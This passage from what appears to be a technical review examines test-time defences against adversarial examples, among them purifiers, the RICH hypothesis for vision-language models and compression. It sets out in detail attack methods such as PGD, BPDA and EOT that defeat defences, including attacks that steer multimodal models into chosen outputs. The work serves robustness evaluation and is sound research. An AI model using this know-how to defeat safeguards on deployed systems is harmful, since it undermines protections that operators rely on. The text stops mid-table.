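Researchers had good reasons to expect adaptation at test time to work. It had already helped classifiers cope with natural problems such as corrupted images. In their conference slides, Croce and colleagues add that an adaptive defence can treat natural and attacked inputs differently. It might therefore avoid the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs that adversarial training tends to cause.

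The defence doesn't know the correct label, so it has to optimise some other quantity, and the purifiers differ mainly in which quantity their designers chose. One compares the network's outputs for two altered copies of the image and adjusts the image until they agree. It repeats this with eleven different limits on the adjustment and keeps the most consistent result, which is why it is so slow. AID-Purifier uses a second network, trained to recognise perturbed images, and changes the image until that network rates it as less likely to be perturbed. Hedge Defense changes the image in the direction that pushes the classifier away from every class at once, on the theory that a wrong prediction is easier to change than a right one.

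The two defences based on model adaptation work inside the network. Closed-loop control assumes that natural images produce activations with a simple structure, and it pushes unusual activations back towards that structure at every layer. SODEF adds a layer whose output settles towards a stable value over time, so that a small disturbance should die away.

In the table below, a base model is robust if it keeps substantial robust accuracy without the added defence. Inference time is relative to the base model alone.

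| Defence | Principle | Base model | Inference time | Reported | Measured | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Adaptation | Robust | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Hedge Defense | Purification | Robust | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Purification | Robust | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier | Purification | Robust | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
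| Contrastive purification | Purification | Robust | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Closed-loop control | Adaptation | Weak | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Consistency purification | Purification | Weak | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Purification | Weak | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Adaptive denoising | Purification | Weak | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Closed-loop control has a smaller budget of 2/255. Its "reported" figure is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the designers' test, whereas the designers had claimed about 50%. Contrastive purification may have been at a disadvantage because hardware limits forced a smaller batch of images than its designers used.

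For the five robust base models, the designers had reported figures between 2.7 and 12.6 points higher than those in the last column, but robust accuracy fell in four cases and stayed the same in the fifth.

The falls are less certain than the lack of gains. Most of these measurements used 1,000 images, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. They could also be due to small differences in the strength of the attacks. AID-Purifier's fall of 5.5 points is harder to dismiss, and its score fell by a similar amount on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes. Hedge Defense lost two points on one base network and was practically unchanged on two others.

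SODEF also claimed a much larger success. In 2021, its designers reported that it raised a network's robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, a level no static network on the later leaderboard reached before 2024. Croce and colleagues measured 64.20%, and RobustBench now lists SODEF with that figure, six places below the network it was meant to improve.

The four weak base models had more room for improvement, and all the defences raised their measured robustness. Three of the gains were between 3.7 and 5.6 points. The exception was adaptive denoising, the purifier discussed under the substitution claim. Its gain is evidence that added computation can create some robustness where there was none, but Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network is more robust with a single pass.

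AID-Purifier fits the same pattern on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Its designers trained their network adversarially, but it had only 10.5% robust accuracy. Adding the purifier raised this to 29.1% when Croce and colleagues attacked it directly, and to 25.0% when they attacked for longer. They also found that ordinary adversarial training could produce a network with more than 40% robust accuracy, so the purifier was partly making up for a poor training run.

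Seven of the nine defences include an extra trained network, which makes it harder to credit their gains to computation alone. Adaptive denoising, for example, uses a network that has learned what clean images look like, so its gain may come from that training as much as from the repeated steps. Separating the two would require changing the number of steps while keeping the extra network fixed, then attacking each version equally hard.

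### Why more confidence cannot add robustness

Most of the nine failures are experimental results, and someone might repair the defences that failed. But logic alone is enough to show that the anti-adversary defence can't work.

The defence first finds the label that the static model scores highest for the input, $\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$. It then takes two gradient steps on the input to increase the model's confidence in $\hat{y}$, and finally classifies the changed input $x'$. The designers reasoned that an attacker lowers the model's confidence, so the defence should raise it.

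The defence has no information about whether $\hat{y}$ is correct. Suppose the model gives an unaltered photograph of a cat a 51% probability of being a cat and 49% of being a dog (invented numbers). The defence might raise the probability of cat to 99%. If an attacker has changed the photograph so that the model gives 51% for dog, the defence might raise dog to 99% instead. In both cases the final label is the one the static model would have given.

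This holds for every input. If the steps raise confidence in $\hat{y}$, then

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') = \hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

The defence therefore does not move the decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs with different labels. The same adversarial examples fool both the static model and the defended one. Their true robust accuracies must be equal, so any difference between the measured figures must come from the attacks.

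The attacks did worse because the usual loss scales the gradient by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls short of 100%. At 51% confidence that factor is 0.49, but at 99.99% it is 0.0001, so the attacker is searching an almost flat surface. Black-box attacks that rely on the confidence scores have the same problem, since the scores barely move until the label changes.

If this is right, attacks that don't depend on the defended model's confidence should work equally well against both models. Croce and colleagues tested two such attacks. When they applied perturbations computed on the static model, both models kept 63.7% accuracy. Under a black-box attack that uses only the final label, both kept 66.6%. The defense's designers had reported 79.2% for the defended model. They had noticed that perturbations computed on the static model also fool the defended one, but they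 left those attacks out of that figure.

One exception is that a gradient step can overshoot and change the label by accident. Croce and colleagues found that this was rare and stopped when they made the steps smaller. These accidents don't give the defence a systematic way to correct errors.

The argument doesn't apply to every test-time defence. A purifier that can turn "dog" back into "cat" has a decision boundary of its own, which could in principle lie further from natural images. But the argument is a good reason to ask what information any new defence has that could correct the first guess once an attacker has made it wrong, because a defence that relies on its own first guess has none.

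### How much nine failures prove

Croce and colleagues call their results disappointing, but they expect that test-time defences could still lead to significant gains, and write that their findings "do not challenge the whole idea". They also suggest that the heavy computation these defences require could become an advantage if it forces the attacker to use even more.

This caution is reasonable. If one in five published test-time defences worked, the chance that nine chosen independently at random would all fail is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. For the five defences with robust base models, the chance is 33%. The sample therefore can't rule out a modest share of successes. It also wasn't random, since the researchers picked recent defences to cover a range of methods, and many of these share parts that could fail for the same reason.

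The nine cases do undermine confidence in the designers' own measurements. All nine defences were less robust than claimed, and four had less than half the claimed robustness. Readers of similar papers should expect the reported robustness to fall when someone else attacks the defence, and should pay most attention to the comparison with the static model under equally strong attacks.

### A later defence that tried to meet the objections

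In response to these criticisms, Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, wanted a defence that would need little compute and survive attacks designed for it. They started from the observation that when an attack succeeds, the neurons that matter most for the true class become about a third less active on average, and those that matter for the wrong class become about a third more active.

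Their defence tries to prevent this shift. Before deployment, it ranks the neurons in a late layer by their importance to each class. One way is to switch off each neuron in turn and record how much the class's score drops. At test time, the network first guesses the class from a slightly noisy copy of the image. It then makes a second pass over the original image, keeping only the fifty or so neurons most important to that guess (more for ImageNet). The two passes together take about twice as long as running the static model.

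Kulkarni and Weng attacked the defence in nine ways and counted an image as robust only if all nine attacks failed. Six of the attacks used perturbations computed on the static model, a method others had used to reveal weaknesses in earlier defences. Across three datasets and several adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy was 0.56 to 3.00 points higher with the defence than without it. On CIFAR-10 they used all 10,000 test images, so gains of one to two points there are unlikely to be sampling error.

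Their most revealing experiment removed parts of the defence one at a time. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10:

| Version | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Second pass with the important neurons, no noise | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Second pass with random neurons, and noise | 56.20% | 56.15% |
| Second pass with the important neurons, and noise | 59.61% | 57.88% |

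Without noise, the defence seems to gain 2.4 points under AutoAttack but gains nothing under the full set. The gain disappears because, as with the anti-adversary defence, a perturbation computed on the static model makes the first guess wrong, and the second pass then keeps the neurons that support the wrong class. Kulkarni and Weng foresaw this weakness and added the noise to make the first guess harder to control.

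The remaining gain of 1.76 points depends on both the noise and the neuron ranking. This makes it more credible than a gain from noise alone, but harder to explain. Noise alone left the first guess about as easy to attack as before, and the second pass depends on that guess. The obvious next test is an attack that concentrates on making the noisy first pass fail, then applies the result to the whole defence. Going by Kulkarni and Weng's descriptions, none of their nine attacks does this. They also designed the attacks that tested their own defence, as most earlier designers had.

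They ran the same attacks on three of the older defences, using different base models from those in the 2022 study. The anti-adversary defence again had no effect. Hedge Defense and SODEF raised or lowered robust accuracy by half a point or less. These results support Croce and colleagues' conclusion that such defences don't improve on a robust static model, although the falls in accuracy were smaller this time.

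Even if the whole gain is real, a defender could get more from better training. The highest robust accuracy Kulkarni and Weng report in their main CIFAR-10 tests is 59.41%, with two passes per image. The leaderboard copied by Ecosyste.ms lists a slightly smaller network from 2023 that reaches 67.31% with one pass. A developer could add the defence to the better network, but Kulkarni and Weng's base models in those tests had between about 50% and 58% robust accuracy, so the results don't show how much it would help there.

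### The same caution applies to new designs

Developers can also alter a finished network once, which adds little or no computation per input. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, does this by suppressing small variations in the network's activations. It scores 73.10% on the leaderboard, compared with 73.71% for the plain network of the same architecture. Another MeanSparse entry scores 68.94%, compared with 71.07%. MeanSparse brings no advantage in these entries, at least.

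More recent work puts the extra mechanism into training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module called A3 that learns to rescale a network's activations. During training, A3 produces two versions of the activations, one with the signals likely to mislead the network strengthened and one with those signals weakened. The loss favours better performance with the weakened version, which is the only one the network uses after deployment. A3 optimises nothing at test time and adds almost no computation, so it counts as a design improvement.

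Gonçalves and colleagues tested it on a small adversarially trained network. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.12% to 58.66% against twenty steps of PGD. Against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, it rose from 44.28% to 47.28%, less than a third of the apparent gain against PGD.

Two older modules in their comparison did worse than A3. Both identify channels in the network that carry misleading signals and suppress them. Each improved the network's result against PGD by one or two points, but lowered its robust accuracy against AutoAttack to slightly below that of the unmodified network. Testing with PGD alone would have made both modules look like improvements. A3's remaining three-point gain could shrink as well, because AutoAttack is a general set of attacks that nobody adapted to A3.

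## The view that computation adds to robustness a model already has

There is little evidence so far that spending extra computation on each input helps a model already trained to be robust. The five defences that Croce and colleagues attacked on robust base models brought no gain, and Kulkarni and Weng measured gains of three points at most. But McDonald and colleagues argue that robust models benefit most from extra computation, provided it is of the right kind. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which they proposed in October 2025 and presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

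The researchers started with o1-v, the image model that kept making mistakes on altered photographs however long it reasoned. They suspected that the model had misread the photographs before it began to reason.

### The argument

According to the hypothesis, test-time compute protects a model better when the model's training data contain more of the components that make up the attacked input. The argument has four premises:

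1. Computation defends a model by helping it follow a security specification, an instruction to disregard the attacker's part of the input. The prompt may state the instruction, or the model may have learned it in training, as a classifier does when it learns to ignore small perturbations.
2. To follow an instruction about an input, a model has to understand the input.
3. An adversarial image is so unlike ordinary training data that a non-robust model misunderstands it, and no amount of further computation repairs the misunderstanding.
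4. A model that has trained on adversarial images and, separately, on instructions can combine the two when it meets them together for the first time. Researchers call this compositional generalisation.

If all four hold, robust models should gain more from computation than non-robust ones, which is the stronger version of the complement claim.

In one of the team's exploratory tests, three models described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to name the subject from each description. The non-robust model described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. The most robust model described a black bird that might be a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" after brief reasoning and "American coot" after longer reasoning. Across all the photographs, more reasoning did not help Claude when it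 worked from the non-robust model's descriptions.

### Attacks with full access to the model

McDonald and colleagues ran their main experiments on three open models that take an image and text and reply in text. All three follow the LLaVA design, in which an encoder turns the image into numbers that a language model can process.

- LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 has an encoder that its developers briefly retrained on adversarial images with a budget of 2/255.
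- Delta2LLaVA-v1.5 had adversarial training at 8/255, both while its encoder learned from web-scale data and while the model learned to answer questions about images.

Under attack at 4/255, their average scores on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5.

The researchers asked each model for a one-word answer about the shape, colour or texture of an object in one of four pictures. An attacker used PGD to make the model give a particular wrong word, such as "cube" for a ball. The defender could add a security specification to the prompt. In one colour test, the specification told the model to trust the accompanying text if the image conflicted with it, and the text was "A red soccer ball sits in the grass." To add computation, the researchers repeated that sentence. They then counted the PGD steps the attacker needed to get the wrong word.

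| Model | ε | No specification | Sentence once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | no success in 100 steps | no success | no success | no success |

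At 64/255, the specification made Delta2 much harder to attack but barely affected FARE and LLaVA. The hypothesis suggests that FARE gained little because the attack was 32 times larger than the largest perturbations it was trained on, which were 2/255. FARE's small gain might instead mean that only very thorough adversarial training is enough, which would make the idea impractical for most developers. If the hypothesis is right, reducing the attack to 16/255 should bring the images closer to FARE's training data and let the specification work. With the smaller attack, FARE's gain rose from 2.5 steps to 8.4, while LLaVA gained almost nothing at either budget.

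The size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation, though. FARE at 16/255 and Delta2 at 64/255 were both attacked with perturbations eight times larger than their training budgets, but FARE gained 8.4 steps and Delta2 gained 37.8. Delta2's adversarial training was also far more extensive, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of perturbation size.

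The perturbed pictures support the idea that a robust model keeps responding to what an image shows. To make LLaVA answer "cube", the attacker added noise that left the ball looking like a ball. To get the same answer from Delta2, the attacker had to give the ball flat sides and corners, and the shape became a more convincing cube when the prompt included the specification. This also makes the score harder to interpret. At 64/255 each colour value can move by a quarter of its range, and if the picture now shows something like a cube, the answer "cube" is wrong mainly because it contradicts the text. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller perturbation limit.

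### What a count of steps can show

The number of steps measures how much computation an attack takes, and Athalye and colleagues' point about slower attacks applies to it. Raising it from 25 to 63 adds only a few dozen gradient computations, and an attack that succeeds at step 63 lowers $R$, the accuracy under the best attack, as much as one that succeeds at step 25.

The white-box experiments provide very little information about $R$. A follow-up test ran every attack twice, making 24 attacks per setting. For Delta2 at 16/255 without the specification, the average was 98.6 steps, with a standard error of 1.4. These figures imply that one attack succeeded, at around step 66, and the other 23 failed and were counted as 100 steps. With the specification, all 24 failed. The measured gain in robustness is therefore one attack in 24, and a longer attack might have erased it.

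Counting steps also tends to favour models that were already hard to attack. If an instruction made every attack take 50% more steps, LLaVA would gain three steps and Delta2 about thirteen. In the main test, the proportional gains from no specification to five repetitions still follow the predicted order, at 19% for LLaVA, 37% for FARE and 149% for Delta2, but in the follow-up they were 63%, 11% and 343%. Delta2 has the largest gain on either measure, but the results don't reliably place FARE ahead of LLaVA.

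### Computation or useful information

Two thirds of Delta2's gain in the main test came from including the specification once. Going from one copy to five added another 12.4 steps, but the standard errors of those averages are between 8 and 10. The follow-up gives better evidence that repetition matters. Its average rose from 39.7 steps with one copy to 53.0 with two and 61.1 with five.

Repetition does more than add computation, however. Five copies of a short sentence are roughly 45 tokens, which take very little compute to process, and each copy emphasises the instruction. More importantly, the sentence in the colour test contains the correct answer, so a model could output "red" by following the prompt, without using the picture. A real defender doesn't know the correct answer beforehand.

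This weakness in the defence makes LLaVA's failure more striking. The prompt supplied the answer and told the model to trust it, but the attacker could make the model output something else within about seven steps. This is good evidence for the premise that an attack can stop a non-robust model from following instructions, but it tells us little about how much protection a defender could gain from more computation.

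To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, McDonald and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with random tokens. At 64/255, the attack on Delta2 took 15.5 steps with no added tokens and between 18.0 and 37.5 with them, with no regular pattern. Random text therefore seems to have some effect, but less than the real sentence. The comparison is rough because this control used one kind of attack on one picture, run twice. If it holds up, most of the benefit comes from the text's meaning rather than from the computation used to process it. The researchers accept this, since they claim only that computation helps when it makes the specification clearer. But it means the experiment doesn't show what more computation on the same information would do.

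A second white-box experiment has a similar limitation. The researchers wrote an insult and a refusal to answer on a photograph of baseball players, then used PGD at 16/255 to push the model into repeating those words. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to produce the attacker's text. They also began the model's reply with a correct description of the players, so the model only had to stop there to obey the specification.

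After 300 steps, the specification raised the attacker's loss on Delta2 from 12.4 to 21.1. It made almost no difference on FARE (7.0 and 7.2), and on LLaVA the attack succeeded. When the reply began with random tokens, Delta2's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3, and when the researchers didn't supply the start of the reply, the specification had little effect on any model. So the large gain needed both a robust model and a correct description from outside the model.

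### Reasoning about altered photographs

The researchers then returned to Attack-Bard, the 200 altered photographs on which o1-v had done badly, and used a more natural form of computation. In the low-compute condition, the model gave only the number of a label. In the high-compute condition, it first described the image in detail in up to 500 tokens, which is a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning. The three LLaVA-type models chose from 30 labels. Two much larger models, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, chose from 1,000, which made their accuracy on the original photographs similar to that of the smaller models.

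| Model | Original photographs, without → with chain of thought | Altered photographs, without → with | p-value, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 0.042 |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 0.0046 |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 0.0045 |
| Llama 90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 0.013 |

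McDonald and colleagues set their significance threshold at 0.01, and on the altered photographs only the gains of FARE and Delta2 meet it. They conclude that only the robust models benefited. That doesn't follow, because LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points could be real and still miss the threshold. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the gains of LLaVA and Qwen would also be significant.

Delta2 gained 11.0 points and LLaVA gained 6.5. The hypothesis depends on this difference of 4.5 points, or nine photographs. Its standard error, estimated from the p-values, is roughly five points, so chance could easily account for the difference.

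Comparing the two halves of the table gives a better argument. All three non-robust models gained less on the altered photographs than on the originals, by 6.0 points for LLaVA, 4.5 for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. The two robust models gained about as much on both. Each difference is small and all five models were tested on the same 200 photographs, but the pattern is consistent. Model size is unlikely to explain it, since Llama and Qwen, the two largest models, also gained less on the altered photographs, as LLaVA did.

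The same comparison shows that the benefit is modest. Before any chain of thought, Delta2 scored 62.0% on both the original and the altered photographs, so the attack had no measurable effect on it. Chain of thought then improved its recognition of photographs in general, including the altered ones. For FARE, the gap between original and altered photographs was 5.5 points both before and after chain of thought. The extra computation did not undo damage from the attack in either model. For LLaVA, the gap widened from 31.5 points to 37.5.

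These results have a simpler explanation than compositional generalisation. Describing a photograph helps a model only if the model can recognise what is in it. Robust models still recognise what is in the altered photographs, so they keep the usual benefit of describing them. This explanation fits the premises about understanding without assuming that models combine separately learned experience of attacks and instructions. McDonald and colleagues also have no separate measure of how well training data reflect an attacked image. They infer it from the amount of adversarial training and the size of the perturbation, which also affect how robust a model is. They expect a model that became robust without adversarial training to benefit too, and testing one would help to distinguish the explanations.

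### A reasoning model before and after adversarial training

The LLaVA-type models differ in more than robustness, and none of them learned to produce long chains of reasoning. The team's most useful comparison avoids both problems. It starts with InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model trained to reason about images. The team retrained the model's image encoder on adversarial examples with a budget of 4/255, then varied how long the original and retrained versions could reason about Attack-Bard photographs.

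When the models chose only among the classes that appear in Attack-Bard, the original gained little from longer reasoning, while the retrained version gained substantially. For one photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

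The contrast is less clear in a harder version of the test, where the models chose from 1,000 classes and all accuracies were between 8% and 15%. The original model improved as its reasoning budget grew to about 8,000 tokens, then mostly levelled off, while the retrained versions rose and fell unevenly up to 64,000. The researchers suggest that retraining may have damaged some of the model's other abilities. To save time, they used small batches of images and only two PGD steps per training image, so retraining with larger batches and more steps might work better.

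These photographs were again made to fool other models. The white-box experiments added text to the prompt, and the reasoning experiments used fixed images, so neither tested an attacker with full access against a robust model that reasons at length. An attacker who can read the reasoning may benefit from it, as Wu and colleagues found with text. One team proposed the hypothesis and designed all these tests, so a replication by outsiders, with their own attacks, would be valuable.

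### Compression on top of robust classifiers

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested a very different kind of computation. Their defence compresses and reconstructs each image before classification, in the hope of removing the perturbation. They used CRDR, a neural compression model that lets users choose how realistic the reconstruction looks. At the realistic setting, it fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the original. Adding one pass through CRDR made inference with an ordinary classifier take about four times as long.

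Compression gave some protection to an ordinary ResNet-50, which had almost none. The combined system kept 19.2% accuracy at 4/255 after 400 steps of PGD. Räber and colleagues then added CRDR to eleven of the most robust ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench and attacked each one with and without it. Accuracy under attack was lower with CRDR every time. At 8/255, the most robust classifier dropped from 51.10% to 46.04%, and the other ten lost between 6.2 and 7.8 points. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, but only by 1.4 to 2.7 points, so the general loss of image quality doesn't explain the whole effect.

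The eleven classifiers come from five research teams and share many design choices, so they are not eleven independent tests. Still, the true losses are probably larger than the measured ones. Räber and colleagues normally used ten PGD steps, which was far too few to find the limits of the defence on the ResNet-50. Its accuracy at 4/255 was 36.1% after ten steps and 19.2% after 400. If the same is true of the robust classifiers, a longer attack would lower their accuracy more with compression than without it.

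The weak classifier gained and the strong ones lost, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts if it covers every kind of test-time compute. Whether it covers compression depends on how one reads the first premise. CRDR receives no instructions, treats every image the same way, and cannot check whether the result helps the classifier resist an attack. On a narrow reading, the hypothesis applies only to computation that a model uses to follow a specification, and these results are not evidence for or against it.

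The narrow reading is the more natural one, but McDonald and colleagues make it hard to apply consistently. In their Attack-Bard tests, no prompt tells the model to resist an attack. They say that the model relies on an implicit specification, learned in training, to classify images without being swayed by small perturbations. An adversarially trained ImageNet classifier has learned the same specification, and removing perturbations seems to serve the same purpose. To exclude compression, they would need to say that the model itself must do the computation and be able to direct it using its understanding of the image.

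With that restriction, the hypothesis is consistent with the compression results, but their general advice to combine training-time and test-time defences is not. A developer who followed it by putting CRDR in front of a robust classifier would have made the system slower and less robust. The advice needs to specify which test-time defences to use, and so far the evidence for it concerns models that can reason about an image in words.

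Räber and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses but tested neither. Compression may discard features that robust classifiers rely on. Alternatively, those classifiers may be too closely adapted to their training images, which were clean or perturbed by PGD, to handle reconstructed ones well. The second explanation fits the hypothesis well, since it attributes the losses to a mismatch between the input and the training data. One could test it by adversarially training a classifier on CRDR's reconstructions, then attacking the combined system as hard as the classifier alone. If the losses turned into gains, the unfamiliar images would have been the cause, and compression might complement a robust model.

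## How a long defence computation can hide the gradient

An attack on a defended model fails either because the model resists it or because the attacker followed a misleading gradient. Supporters and sceptics of test-time compute as a defence disagree first of all about which explanation fits the reported gains.

The second explanation is gradient masking. Defences that compute a lot are particularly prone to it, because an attacker who uses gradients has to trace them back through every step of the defence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) distinguishes masking from real robustness geometrically. To make a model more robust, a defence has to push the decision boundary further from the image. A defence that masks gradients leaves the boundary where it was and changes only the gradient's direction.

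### A defence that rounds its input

A single input value is enough to show this. Suppose a classifier gives the value $x$ a score of $20(x - 0.55)$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The defender adds a step that rounds $x$ to one decimal place, hoping to remove small perturbations:

$$s(x) = 20\,\big(\mathrm{round}(x) - 0.55\big).$$

Take $x = 0.58$ and a perturbation budget of 0.08. The defence rounds 0.58 to 0.6, so the score is +1 and the answer is "yes". The attacker now needs the derivative. Every value between 0.55 and 0.65 rounds to 0.6, so a tiny change in $x$ doesn't change the score, and the derivative is zero. PGD multiplies its step by the sign of the derivative, which is also zero. If it starts at 0.58, it stays there however many steps it takes. (A random start might land below 0.55 by luck, but that won't help with an image that has 150,000 values.)

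An evaluator would count the model as robust on this input, but at 0.50, which is within the budget, the score is −1. The answer still changes to "no" just below 0.55, exactly where it did before the defender added the rounding.

### Three causes

Athalye and colleagues identified the main causes of gradient masking in 2018. They call masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients", and they describe three kinds.

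Shattered gradients come from steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding or choosing the best of several candidate images. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to save memory and computation. An attacker can often fool these networks with examples computed on a full-precision copy, even though they look resistant to simple gradient attacks.

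Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence feeds the output of each step into the next, because the derivative of the whole chain is the product of the derivatives of the steps. If each of fifty steps has a slope of 0.1, the product is $10^{-50}$, which the usual 32-bit number format rounds to zero. If each has a slope of 10, the product is $10^{50}$, which is too large for the format. The same thing happens with an image, which has many values with different slopes, so some parts of the gradient disappear and others swamp the rest.

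Gradients become stochastic when a defence uses randomness, such as adding fresh noise or cropping the image differently on each run. The gradient an attacker computes on one run is specific to that run's noise or crop, which will be different on the next run.

A static network that makes one pass can have any of these problems, but extra test-time compute tends to introduce all three. A typical purifier adds random noise, then repeats a cleaning step many times, and may round or clip the image at each step. A reasoning model picks each token from a fixed list, usually with some randomness, and feeds it back in before picking the next. Such a defence may still work, but a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

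To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, which were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method.

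### Running the real defence forwards and a stand-in backwards

Their answer to shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards to see what it does to the input, but computes the gradient as if a simpler, smoother function had done the work. Let $g$ be the defence and $f$ the classifier behind it. A purifier is supposed to return nearly the same image, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The gradient then becomes

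$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes how the classifier's output would change if the cleaned image changed, and uses the result to alter the original image.

In the rounding example, the classifier's own slope is 20, so the attacker knows that a lower $x$ should mean a lower score. With steps of 0.02, the first step reaches 0.56, where the score is still +1. The second reaches 0.54, which rounds to 0.5, and the score drops to −1. Using the whole budget of 0.08 to reach 0.50 also gives −1. From the true derivative alone, the attacker would have had no reason to take the first 0.02 step, because it did not lower the score.

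Suppose the defender rounds fifty times instead of once. Rounding 0.6 again gives 0.6, so the other 49 roundings change nothing. The defended model gives the same answer to every input as before, so the same adversarial examples fool it. The attacker can leave the extra roundings out when computing the gradient.

Real defences are more complicated, but BPDA has worked on many of them. PixelDefend uses an image generator to search near the input for a more probable image, and its designers claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255. They thought it impractical to attack the defence by backpropagating through the whole search, because this would take too much compute and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to skip the search on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. When they combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier,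 the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

The forward pass still has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes against PixelDefend, the attack did not work at all. BPDA also usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

Masked gradients during training can also make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%. Athalye and colleagues' explanation is that the designers trained the network on examples from a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

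For defences that run an optimisation loop, Athalye and colleagues also suggest a method called reparameterisation. The attacker searches only those images near the original that the purifier would return unchanged. An adversarial example found this way survives the purifier, so the attacker doesn't need the gradient of the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce, so in theory it would leave these examples unchanged and fail completely. In practice its search was imperfect and altered them anyway. A BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of images, making Defense-GAN the one defence the paper broke only partially. An attacker can therefore have a good argument that adversarial examples exist and still fail to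 find many of them, so a failed BPDA attack doesn't prove that a defence is robust.

### Averaging over the randomness

The standard answer to randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a random change $t$ to the input, the attacker tries to fool the model on average over all such changes. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

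At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defence $k$ times with fresh randomness and averages the gradients. Suppose, for illustration, that the true average slope for one colour value is 1 and single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. One run then gives the wrong direction about 42% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces this to about 2% but takes 100 times as much compute.

One of the nine defences resized each image at random and padded it with a random border. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of these changes, and the model kept 32.8% accuracy. They wrote that an attack using many more changes would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack with EOT, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

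EOT doesn't help if every run has a zero gradient, because the average of many zeros is zero. Against a defence that rounds and adds noise, the attacker needs BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the noise. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA and EOT against two defences that rebuilt parts of the image at random.

Some designers now limit their claims accordingly. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes SAFER, which combines predictions for randomly altered copies of each input. The paper reports tests with EOT and concludes that its claims hold for black-box transfer attacks, but that defending against an attacker who adapts fully to SAFER remains an open problem.

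### Fifty rounds of JPEG

JPEG, the common photo format, is a real version of the rounding example because it compresses images by rounding. Earlier work had suggested that compressing an image repeatedly protects a classifier better than compressing it once. Räber and colleagues tested this on ImageNet at 8/255. They varied the number of compressions in the defence separately from the number through which the attacker computed the gradient.

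| Rounds in the defence | Rounds in the attacker's gradient | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
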